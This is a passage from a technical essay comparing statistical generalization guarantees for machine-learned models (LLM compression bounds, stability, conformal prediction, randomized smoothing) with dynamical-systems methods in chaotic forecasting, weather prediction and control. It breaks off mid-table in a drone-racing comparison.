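The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity are subtler measures of a class than the number of its members, because they measure how well the class can fit arbitrary labels. For neural networks they gave vacuous bounds, which guaranteed no more than random guessing would achieve. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that networks are often flexible enough to fit training data with random labels. Some parameter settings therefore fit every training example but fail on new ones, and a bound for the whole class has to allow for them. The same can happen when engineers keep the network fixed and search for the best prompt. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens (words or pieces of words) gives $V^L$ prompts of length $L$, which is enough to make such bounds vacuous when examples are few, according to *Prompts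 Generalize with Low Data* (2025).

### Bounds that favour compressible models

Newer bounds do not treat all models alike. Before seeing the data, the statistician gives each model $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the true average loss, $\hat R(h)$ the average loss on $m$ independent training examples, and $\Delta$ the range of the loss. The usual choice of prior favours models with short descriptions, so that a model that compresses to a file of $C$ bits gets a probability of roughly $2^{-C}$. A classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits and has trained on a million examples then has a margin of about 6 points, however many parameters it had before compression.

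PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends this idea from single models to probability distributions over models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the theory to language models used as judges.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2023. They trained a network with the GPT-2 small architecture in a restricted form that compresses to very few bits, and proved that its first guess at the next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. This model often wrote ungrammatical text. When they trained the same architecture normally, it wrote reasonable sentences and its loss on fresh text was 4.35 bits per token. But they could prove only that this loss was below 70.76, which is not a useful guarantee because random guessing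 gives 15.62.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as a data point, using an inequality that does not require the tokens to be independent. Their evaluation data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, so the models needed much less compression. For Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bits per parameter, they proved that the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version is 58.3%, because its file is much larger. However, these bounds apply only when the next token is drawn afresh for contexts already in the data, so they do not cover new documents.

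Finzi and colleagues studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. In a typical case, they calculate that the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 13.5% on (geometric) average. The true loss is therefore at most about 3.8 nats, or an average probability of at least 2.2%. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats, or a probability of 0.002%. The bound improves as models grow.

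*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a more efficient compression method that uses two models. A student model generates candidate training samples, and a teacher model trained on real data selects the ones the student will learn from. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so a list of the selections is enough to rebuild the student. For models with the best ratio of data to parameters, this list takes about 1 bit per parameter, compared with 4 in the previous approach. The resulting bound applies only to the student, not the teacher, and tightens with scale. If the trend continued, the gap between training loss and guaranteed loss would shrink to zero.

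These bounds concern next-token prediction, which is not what most users care about. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Zhu, Alur and Kang count only the bits needed to describe how training changed the base model, and compress that change almost 15,000-fold. The accuracy they guarantee is within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured.

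For measuring how good a finished model is, a test on 10,000 fresh examples, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, is better than the compression bounds. The bounds are more useful for explaining why such large networks do not simply memorise their training data. They support the defenders on that point, but they all assume that future data will resemble past data.

### Stability as statisticians mean it

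Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff took a different route in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). Instead of counting models, they relied on algorithmic stability. Suppose that replacing one of the $n$ training examples never changes the loss on any input by more than $\beta$, and that losses lie between 0 and $M$. Their argument then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \beta + (2n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

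With $n = 10{,}000$, $M = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1/n$, the margin is about 3.7 points. With $\beta = 0.01$ it exceeds 200 points and is useless, so $\beta$ has to shrink about as fast as $1/n$. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that $\beta$ shrinks this fast for several methods that penalise complicated solutions, such as regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

In 2010, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called a problem learnable if some learning rule comes arbitrarily close to the best available model as data accumulate, whatever the source of the data. They proved that a problem is learnable exactly when some rule both comes close to minimising the training loss and is stable, on average, when one example is replaced. They also found learnable problems for which bounds over the whole class of models fail, so stability can explain learning in some cases where those bounds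 cannot.

Statistics therefore has its own stability theory, with theorems as exact as those of Andronov and Smale. These theorems cover the effect of replacing one training example, when the replacement and the test examples come from the same source as the original data. They do not cover changes to the finished system or its surroundings, which are the critics' concern. Algorithmic stability also does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "cat" is perfectly stable, with $\beta = 0$.

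### Guarantees for individual predictions

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a set of possible labels to each prediction. For example, the designer takes 999 labelled pictures not used in training and scores how badly the classifier did on each, using a measure such as one minus the probability it gave the correct label. The 900th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new picture, the method outputs every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

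If the new picture comes from the same source, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%. The picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of falling within the cut-off. As with the held-out test, the guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier will produce large sets.

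The 90% is an average over all pictures. If a tenth of them are night scenes, the sets could contain the correct label for every daytime picture and for none of the night ones, and the guarantee would still hold. The designer can calibrate separately for night scenes if there are enough labelled ones, but cannot calibrate separately for each possible picture.

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee about one particular input. The method classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to its pixels, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if this answer has probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, it stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

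$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, the radius is about 0.5. Since $p$ has to be estimated by sampling, the certificate itself holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range, or all of the roughly 150,000 values in a typical picture to change by about a thousandth each. This is so small that a slight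 rotation of the picture would usually exceed it.

Of the guarantees in this section, smoothing comes closest to what the critics want, because it covers deliberate changes to the input and holds wherever the input came from. But it establishes only that the answer stays the same, not that the answer is right or ought to stay the same. Ullrich and colleagues' distinction between robustness and sensitivity matters here.

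### When the source of the data changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the situations in which the model is used. Bottou imagines an advertisement for a program that recognises 1,000 kinds of object with an error rate below 1%. The error guarantee applies to one particular distribution of images and is lost if that distribution changes.

An experiment by Bottou and three colleagues shows how bad the loss can be. They trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low (0–4) and high (5–9), but deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so that a classifier using shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. In the training data the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, which made it a better clue than shape, but in a further test set it matched only 10% of the time. The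 network scored 84.3% under the training conditions and 10.1% on the further set, where random guessing would have scored 50%. A rule using only colour would have scored almost the same as the network in both cases.

A second network, trained with a penalty for relying on relations that differed between the two training conditions, scored 70.8% and 66.9%. It did worse than the first network on the ordinary held-out test. Bottou adds that such methods have disappointed on real problems, where they sometimes bring a small improvement.

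Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make a more general argument. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data, compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. They conclude that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. They also point to a theorem about Bayesian learning, in which the learner weighs all settings of the parameters by how well they explain the data. For large $n$, the learner prefers the kind of solution with the smaller value of

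$$n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ a measure of complexity. If an unintended solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended one but a complexity lower by 10, this formula favours it until there are about 117,000 examples. Whether ordinary training follows the same preference is still a hypothesis.

Shifts also happen to deployed systems. Carchidi cites a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, when some of Waymo's self-driving cars reached traffic lights that weren't working and stopped in the street with their hazard lights on.

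Statistical theory does have something to offer here. Let $P$ be the old source of inputs with their correct labels and $Q$ the new one, and let $d(P,Q)$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then

$$\text{error under } Q \;\le\; \text{error under } P + d(P,Q)$$

A test set drawn from $P$ is not enough to estimate $d(P,Q)$, so a bound on that distance has to come from another source. Without one, the remedy is to collect labelled examples from $Q$ and test the model again. If the new examples played no part in choosing the model, the complexity penalty disappears and only the ordinary test margin remains, as Zhu and colleagues show for their fine-tuned models.

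### A classifier on the double well

The double well from the previous section, $dx/dt = x - x^3 + \mu$, is simple enough that the effect of a shift can be calculated exactly. Suppose a classifier predicts which attractor a trajectory will reach from its starting point, and the starting points are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It learns from examples at $\mu = 0$, where the boundary between the two basins of attraction is at 0, so it predicts "left" below 0 and "right" above. It makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests. If its true error rate were above 0.03%, the probability of a perfect score would be below 5%, so 0.03% is a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate.

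Now the push $\mu$ changes and the classifier stays as it was.

| Push $\mu$ | Boundary | Attractors | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | two | at most about 0.03% |
| 0.1 | −0.101 | two | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | −0.209 | two | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.339 | two | 17% |
| 0.4 | none | one | 50% |

At $\mu = 0.2$ the system is well inside the margin of 0.385, and it still has two attractors and a boundary between them. But every trajectory that starts between −0.209 and 0 now ends on the right, while the classifier still predicts "left". Structural stability guarantees that there will be a boundary, but not its position. The classifier's error rises to 29% as $\mu$ approaches 0.385, and jumps to 50% when the left attractor disappears.

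The starting points are still uniform between −1 and 1, so an engineer who monitored only the inputs would not notice the change. The other guarantees do not protect against it either. For a start at −0.15 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 93% of the noisy copies fall below 0, which certifies the answer "left" within a radius of 0.15, from −0.30 to 0. The certificate remains valid at $\mu = 0.2$ because the classifier has not changed, but the certified answer is now wrong for most of that interval. If conformal sets calibrated at $\mu = 0$ contain one label each, their coverage falls to 89.5%.

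A statistical guarantee can also hold where structural stability fails, so neither kind of guarantee implies the other. When $\mu$ is exactly $2/(3\sqrt{3})$, the left attractor merges with the boundary at −0.577. Trajectories that start below that point still come to rest there, and the others go to the right. A classifier can learn this rule and pass 10,000 tests without a mistake, which gives the same limit of 0.03% on its error rate. But any increase in $\mu$, however small, removes the resting point. Every trajectory then eventually goes to the right, and the classifier's error rate becomes 21%.

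An engineer who has both the equation and the test result can prove more than either gives alone. If $\mu$ is certain to stay between −0.2 and 0.2, the equation limits how far the boundary can move. Together with the test at $\mu = 0$, this limit proves that the error will never exceed about 10.5%. There is no such equation for pictures of cats, so the error there cannot be bounded this way.

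## Forecasting chaos and weather with learned models and with equations

Researchers can forecast with either approach, by fitting a flexible model to past measurements or by writing down equations and solving them forward in time. They can then score the forecasts against what happened. They can also change the system after training to test the critics' main worry, that the forecasts will no longer hold. However, forecasting is only a proxy for intelligence, because a forecasting model predicts a fixed set of quantities and does not set goals, act on the world or take on unfamiliar tasks.

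### The Lyapunov time

Chaotic systems are a demanding test because small errors in a forecast grow quickly. If a forecast starts with a small error $d$, the error after time $t$ is on average about

$$d\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. For Lorenz's equations $\lambda$ is about 0.9, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 of the equations' time units.

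Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits. Even with the exact equations and a starting state known to that precision, a forecast would stop tracking the true trajectory after about 37 Lyapunov times.

No forecast can follow a chaotic trajectory indefinitely, so researchers also score a forecast's long-run statistics, meaning how often the predicted trajectory visits each region of the state space. A forecast can get the date of every storm wrong and still reproduce the climate correctly. Lorenz's equations have definite long-run statistics to compare a forecast with, because Tucker proved that almost every starting point in the basin of attraction gives the same long-run averages.

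### Ample data and scarce data

*Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems. In the main experiment, each method trained on ten typical cycles of a simulated trajectory, with 100 points per cycle, and then continued the trajectory using its own predictions as input.

Some of the methods were general-purpose networks with no built-in assumptions about the source of the data, such as transformers and NBEATS, a network that builds its forecast in successive layers. Others had a structural prior, which is knowledge about the system's form that the designer builds in before learning. A neural ODE, for example, learns a vector field and solves it numerically. A reservoir computer feeds the data into a fixed random network and fits only the final linear layer. A newer version fits a weighted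 sum of past values and their products instead of using a random network.

The best models, mostly large general-purpose networks, stayed accurate for 14 Lyapunov times on average, compared with about 5 before large machine-learning models became common. When Gilpin varied the amount of training data, the neural ODE and the newer reservoir computer improved steeply at first but then levelled off, and the large networks overtook them. NBEATS did well with both small and large amounts of data. Reservoir computers came close to the best models with about a hundredth of the training time.

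These results suggest that a structural prior can make up for a shortage of data, but that its advantage fades as data accumulate. The prior also has to suit the system. Most of the 135 systems have equations dominated by products of two variables, and the newer reservoir computer includes such products among its built-in terms. A designer who guessed the wrong form would have less reason to expect the same benefit.

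None of the 24 methods was given the equations. The true trajectories came from solving those equations on a computer, so a forecaster who had them would have won almost automatically. Gilpin's experiment therefore compares learned models that differ in how much structure is built in. It also kept each system's equations the same between training and testing.

### Accurate steps and wrong statistics

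A learned model can predict the next step well and still get the system's long-run behavior wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from Lorenz's system. One had an average error below 5% on 8,000 test points, low enough to pass an ordinary held-out test. But when they ran it forward from a random starting point, it followed a path unlike almost any true trajectory and visited states at the wrong frequencies.

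They then trained the networks to match derivatives as well. Let $F$ be the map that carries the true system forward by one short time step, and $F_\theta$ the learned version. The new loss at a state $x$ is

$$\|F_\theta(x)-F(x)\|^2 + c\,\|DF_\theta(x)-DF(x)\|^2$$

where $DF$ is the matrix of first derivatives and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The table compares the results for three types of network. The first measure is the average distance by which one would have to move the states the model visits to reproduce the true distribution. The second is the combined error in the system's three Lyapunov exponents.

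| Network | Trained to match | Distance from true distribution | Error in Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | values only | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | values and derivatives | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual | values only | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | values and derivatives | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier | values only | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | values and derivatives | 1.31 | 0.05 |

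The definition of structural stability helps to explain the improvement, because it considers only changes that are small in both values and derivatives. Ordinary training controls only the values. The extra term also controls the derivatives, which makes the learned system a C¹-small change to the true one.

Park and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this is enough. It starts from shadowing, a classical property of uniformly hyperbolic systems. If the learned map stays close to the true one in values and derivatives along its own path, some true trajectory stays near that path throughout. But that trajectory may be unusual. For example, a chaotic system usually contains periodic trajectories that repeat forever, although almost no starting point leads to them. The theorem therefore also assumes that the shadowing trajectories are typical. Under these assumptions, the model's long-run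 statistics are close to the true ones.

A low prediction error does not establish that this assumption holds. On the "plucked tent map", a model trained with derivatives matched both values and derivatives well but still produced the wrong Lyapunov exponents. Lorenz's attractor is not hyperbolic either, so the good results there are experimental evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

Matching derivatives also takes a lot of computation when a system has many variables. Park and colleagues tried it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of spatial chaos, using 127 variables. The best network trained with derivatives matched more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, while the best network trained without derivatives matched only two.

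Models with the wrong long-run behaviour passed held-out tests, which is a problem for defenders who rely on those tests. The fix came from dynamical systems theory, but it was an extra term in a statistical training loss.

### Forecasters trained in advance

Gilpin's methods had to train on each system before forecasting it. Newer models train on a large collection of series and then forecast an unfamiliar one from a short sample, called the context, without retraining. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested Chronos, a transformer trained on about 100 billion observations, none from chaotic systems. They gave it a context of 512 points from one variable at a time.

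The larger versions of Chronos stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time. They outperformed every model that Zhang and Gilpin trained on those same points, except NBEATS. This result isn't directly comparable to Gilpin's 14 Lyapunov times, because the earlier models were given all of a system's variables and Gilpin allowed a larger error before counting a forecast as lost. The newer reservoir computer, which had done well with scarce data in the earlier study, did worse than Chronos here. The advantage of a structural prior therefore depends on which measurements are available as well as how many.

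Chronos also preserved much of the shape of the attractors after its forecasts had diverged from the individual trajectories. Zhang and Gilpin traced much of this success to "context parroting", in which the model finds an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest one and copies what came next. When they made the underlying system drift, Chronos's forecasts got worse.

In a follow-up, Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote an algorithm that does nothing else:

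1. Take the last few values of the context.
2. Find the earlier stretch of the same length that matches them most closely.
3. Copy the values that followed that stretch, and repeat them until the forecast is long enough.

With a context of 512 points, this algorithm had lower forecast error than all six pretrained models in the main comparison and reproduced the shape of the attractor more accurately. It also did well on electrocardiograms and measurements from electronic circuits, although some pretrained models scored better on particular metrics.

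The algorithm works because a chaotic system keeps returning close to its earlier states. How close depends on the attractor's fractal dimension $d$, a measure of how much space it fills. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error of the first copied step shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$L^{-1/d}$$

where $L$ is the length of the context. If the dimension is 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as much context. If it is 10, it takes ten billion times as much. Copying is therefore a good strategy for the small systems in these tests, but a hopeless one for systems that take many more dimensions to describe.

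The success of copying is also a reason to doubt the scores. A forecast that repeats forever is periodic, so it cannot be chaotic, yet this one reproduced the attractors' statistics better than models trained on billions of data points. Zhang and Gilpin warn that copying can score well on both short-term and long-term measures without the ability they are meant to test. They recommend testing abilities that copying does not provide, such as forecasting how a system behaves after its parameters change.

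DynaMix, one of the models that the copying algorithm beat, draws heavily on dynamical systems theory. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) built it from several small recurrent networks and a mechanism that sets each network's weight at every step. It has only about 10,000 parameters, and they trained it on 34 simulated systems. The training method corrects the model's state towards the data at chosen intervals, so that the model can run on its own between corrections without its errors growing out of control.

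On 54 unfamiliar systems, DynaMix reproduced long-run statistics better than Chronos and other pretrained models. The comparison included Panda, which Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained on 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems. In an example with the Lorenz system, Hemmer and Durstewitz put the true largest Lyapunov exponent at 0.87. The exponent was about 0.96 for DynaMix's forecast and about 0.02 for Chronos's, because the Chronos forecast was almost periodic.

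It is hard to say whether DynaMix or plain copying is better, because Zhang and Gilpin gave every model one variable at a time, while DynaMix is designed to use all the variables together. They did confirm that DynaMix preserves the long-run shape of attractors. On real data, it reproduced the long-run statistics of soil temperature better than the other pretrained models, but did worse than Chronos on road traffic. Hemmer and Durstewitz also report severe difficulties when a system's statistics change over time or it passes a tipping point.

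Later results are mixed. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) reports that a forecaster built on a language model outperformed its competitors on both trajectory error and attractor measures. But *Noise Titration* (2026) reports that many pretrained forecasters' predictions become uninformative on chaotic systems, and that these forecasters do even worse when the system's parameters drift or switch.

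### Past a tipping point

A tipping point is a harder test than an unfamiliar system because all the training data come from one side of it. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) used a model of a food chain in which a resource, its consumers and their predators fluctuate chaotically. A parameter $K$ sets how much of the resource the environment can support. When $K$ is below about 0.99976, the fluctuations continue forever, but above that value they continue for a while and then the predators die out.

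Zhai and colleagues trained transformers and reservoir computers at $K = 0.97$, 0.98 and 0.99, giving them the value of $K$ along with the data. Both forecast well at those values. The researchers then raised $K$ past the threshold and checked whether the forecasts collapsed. They did the same for a model of an electrical grid and for the Ikeda map, which describes light in an optical cavity. For each system and type of model, they trained 50 networks and ran each from 20 starting segments.

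| System | True threshold | Reservoir computers: collapses forecast | Their threshold | Transformers: collapses forecast | Their threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 100% | 0.99986 | 38% | 1.14958 |
| Electrical grid | 2.98983 | 100% | 2.98983 | under 1% | 3.02578 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 100% | 1.0073 | 0% | none |

The transformers had an advantage in this comparison, because Zhai and colleagues searched a wider range of parameter values for them and counted a collapse as a success even if it came far too late. The transformers also had about a thousand times as many adjustable parameters and needed far more training data.

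The reservoir computer's state $r$ changes from one step to the next according to

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,r_t + \alpha\tanh\big(W r_t + W_{\text{in}}\,x_t + W_p\,(p+p_0)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the target system and $p$ is its parameter, such as $K$. The matrices $W$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_p$ are fixed, $\alpha$ sets the speed of change and $p_0$ is a constant. Training fits only a linear layer that turns $r$ into a forecast. When the forecast replaces $x$, the model becomes a dynamical system with parameter $p$, so increasing $p$ can destroy its attractor, as it does in the target system. The transformer calculates the next value from a window of at most 512 earlier ones. Zhai and colleagues suggest that it learns to continue the patterns in that window without learning how stability depends on $p$.

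They present this explanation as heuristic, and it is incomplete because a transformer that feeds its forecasts back into its window is also a dynamical system, with the contents of the window as its state. It could in principle have a tipping point in the right place. They leave open whether larger transformers, or ones trained on more varied parameter values, would succeed.

The result still favours the structural dynamical approach, since the model whose form resembled the target system extrapolated much better. But a reservoir computer is also fitted to data, and nothing guarantees that it will extrapolate correctly. Two systems can behave almost identically at the three training values and differ beyond them, so the data alone cannot determine what happens there. The tests were also small and close to the threshold, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reservoir computers are hard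 to scale up. Anyone with the food-chain equations could locate the threshold by solving them at different values of $K$.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather is a much larger chaotic system, and people use forecasts from both approaches. To make a physics-based forecast, forecasters first estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations with a recent short forecast. A computer model then divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture in small time steps. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model represents their effects with approximate formulas that its developers have tuned against observations. Forecasters usually run the model many times from slightly different starting states to see how uncertain the forecast is.

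A learned model usually starts from the same estimate of the current state as an equation-based model. A neural network then predicts the state of the atmosphere several hours later, and its output becomes the input for the next step. This takes far less computation than solving the equations.

Most such networks train on reanalysis data, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. Meteorologists make it by running a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations from the time. The model fills the gaps between observations in a physically consistent way. The success of learned weather models therefore depends partly on equations, which helped to produce both the training data and the starting state.

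Learned weather models moved from research into routine use within a few years. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that GenCast, which generates many possible forecasts from one starting state, was more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble on most measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs that ensemble, now has its own learned model, AIFS.

AIFS has been fully operational since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025). The update added layers that keep the network's outputs within physical limits, a simple form of structural prior. One such limit is that rainfall cannot be negative. These constraints substantially improved the rainfall forecasts, and the main scores for the upper atmosphere also improved. Both comparisons are with the previous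 version of AIFS, so they do not show how AIFS compares with a physics-based model. ECMWF continues to run its physics-based model alongside AIFS.

### Weather outside the record

Average scores contain little information about events that are rare or absent in the training data. In 2025, Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from the training data of a learned weather model and retrained it. The model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, which were stronger than any left in its training data. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, however, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

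In physics-based simulations, very small errors in the starting state grow rapidly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found a different failure in a learned model, which did not reproduce this rapid growth. If the real atmosphere behaved as the model did, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts, the model behaved much more like a physics-based one. Someone who only wants next week's weather might therefore never notice the fault, but a scientist using the model to study predictability would get the wrong answer.

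Some models designed to forecast several days also drift into physically impossible states when researchers run them for months or years, a weakness similar to the one Park and colleagues found in Lorenz's system. Errors too small to affect a ten-day score can accumulate over thousands of steps.

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that Google researchers published in 2024, uses a conventional solver for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and neural networks in place of the approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. The researchers trained the two parts together so that they would work well in combination over many time steps. NeuralGCM predicted the weather about as well as leading models and could also simulate the climate over decades when given sea surface temperatures. But the researchers found that it did not extrapolate reliably to a much warmer climate.

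Good scores on recent weather are strong evidence that a model is accurate in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence about conditions nobody has sampled. Similarly, data from one basin of attraction may not show what happens in another. Sun and colleagues removed known storms from the training data, which is a useful way to imitate an unprecedented event, but it covers only events that someone has recorded or thought to simulate.

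Physics-based models also lack this guarantee, because nobody has proved that an operational weather model is structurally stable. Such a model has many millions of variables, and Tucker needed a long computer-assisted proof for a system with three. Its formulas for clouds and rain can also switch abruptly between regimes, while the theorems on structural stability assume smooth equations.

Forecasters trust these models mainly because they have checked the models' forecasts against the weather for decades. That record is a kind of held-out test with new examples every day, although successive days are not independent and the climate is changing. The equations are another reason for trust, since energy and mass will still be conserved in a warmer climate. The approximate formulas justify less trust, because their developers tuned them to the observed climate.

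## Controllers that learn and controllers that come with proofs

Unlike a weather forecast, a controller acts on the system it measures, so its mistakes can feed back and grow. Control engineers therefore like to prove, before they switch a machine on, that it will settle into stable behavior, and they have had the mathematics to do so since the nineteenth century. If proofs give the structural dynamical approach a practical advantage anywhere, it should be in control engineering.

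### Lyapunov functions and contraction

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)$ and has an equilibrium at 0. A (global) Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
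- $V$ grows without limit as the state moves far away.
- $V$ never rises along a trajectory, which means that $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le 0$ at every state.

A system that has such a function is Lyapunov stable. If $V$ strictly falls everywhere except at the equilibrium, every trajectory also converges to the equilibrium. Two lines of equations are enough for an example:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x - y$$

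Take $V = x^2 + y^2$, the squared distance from the origin. Its rate of change is

$$2x(-x+y) + 2y(-x-y) = -2x^2 - 2y^2 = -2V$$

so $V$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2t}$, and every trajectory spirals into the origin. The proof also leaves a definite margin for errors in the equations. If the true rates differ from the written ones by at most $k$ times the distance from the origin, $V$ still falls at a rate of at least $2(1-k)V$, so the system settles for any $k$ below 1. Theorems on structural stability do not supply a number like this.

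Many systems settle only from some starting points, and a Lyapunov function can certify a region of those points. For the double well with no push, $dx/dt = x - x^3$, the function $V = (x-1)^2$ changes at the rate $-2x(x+1)(x-1)^2$, which is negative for every positive $x$ except 1. This proves that trajectories starting between 0 and 2 end at the right-hand attractor, $x = 1$.

Finding $V$ is the hard part. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) point out in *Global Lyapunov functions* that mathematicians still have no general method for finding such a function, or even for showing that one exists.

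Contraction is a stronger property. Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, call a system contracting if any two of its trajectories $x_1$ and $x_2$ approach each other exponentially:

$$\|x_1(t)-x_2(t)\| \le L\,e^{-ct}\,\|x_1(0)-x_2(0)\|$$

for some $L \ge 1$ and $c > 0$. The two-line example is contracting with $L = c = 1$, because the difference between two of its trajectories obeys the same equations. The double well is not, since it has two attractors. A bounded disturbance can push a contracting system only a bounded distance off course, which convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee by itself.

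### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A controller designed from equations is not necessarily robust. In the 1960s engineers developed linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The engineer models the machine with linear equations and the noise with bell curves, and sets penalties for deviations and control effort. The method produces a filter that estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule that acts on the estimate. No other controller has a lower average penalty under that model.

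When sensors measure the whole state directly and no filter is needed, the optimal rule has a guaranteed margin for error. The system stays stable as long as the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the commands) is more than half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. In 1978 the American engineer John Doyle showed that no margin is guaranteed once the controller has to rely on a filter.

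Doyle's counterexample has two variables. The penalties and noise levels determine a feedback gain $f$ and a filter gain $d$. If the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires

$$1 + (1-m)\,f\,d > 0$$

When both gains are 10, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong. Higher gains can make this margin arbitrarily small. With $m = 1$ the system is provably stable and has a Lyapunov function, but the proof applies only to the model, and the engineer could not be sure that the real machine matched it. Doyle's result helped to motivate robust control, in which engineers design for a stated range of models instead of one.

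### A race between optimal control and reinforcement learning

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared the two traditions directly. The task was to fly a four-rotor drone through a series of gates in the shortest time, on a track designed by a professional pilot. They tested three controllers:

- **Trajectory tracking** is a form of optimal control. It calculates the fastest possible trajectory in advance, which takes hours, and then keeps the drone as close to it as possible.
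- **Contouring control**, also a form of optimal control, follows a path without a fixed timetable and balances progress along the path against deviation from it.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a neural network in simulation. The network earns a reward for each bit of progress towards the centre of the next gate, and loses reward for collisions and fast rotation.

All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in simulation from 50 starting positions, first with that model (while varying thrust and drag) and then with a more realistic aerodynamic model. Finally, they flew a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

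| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
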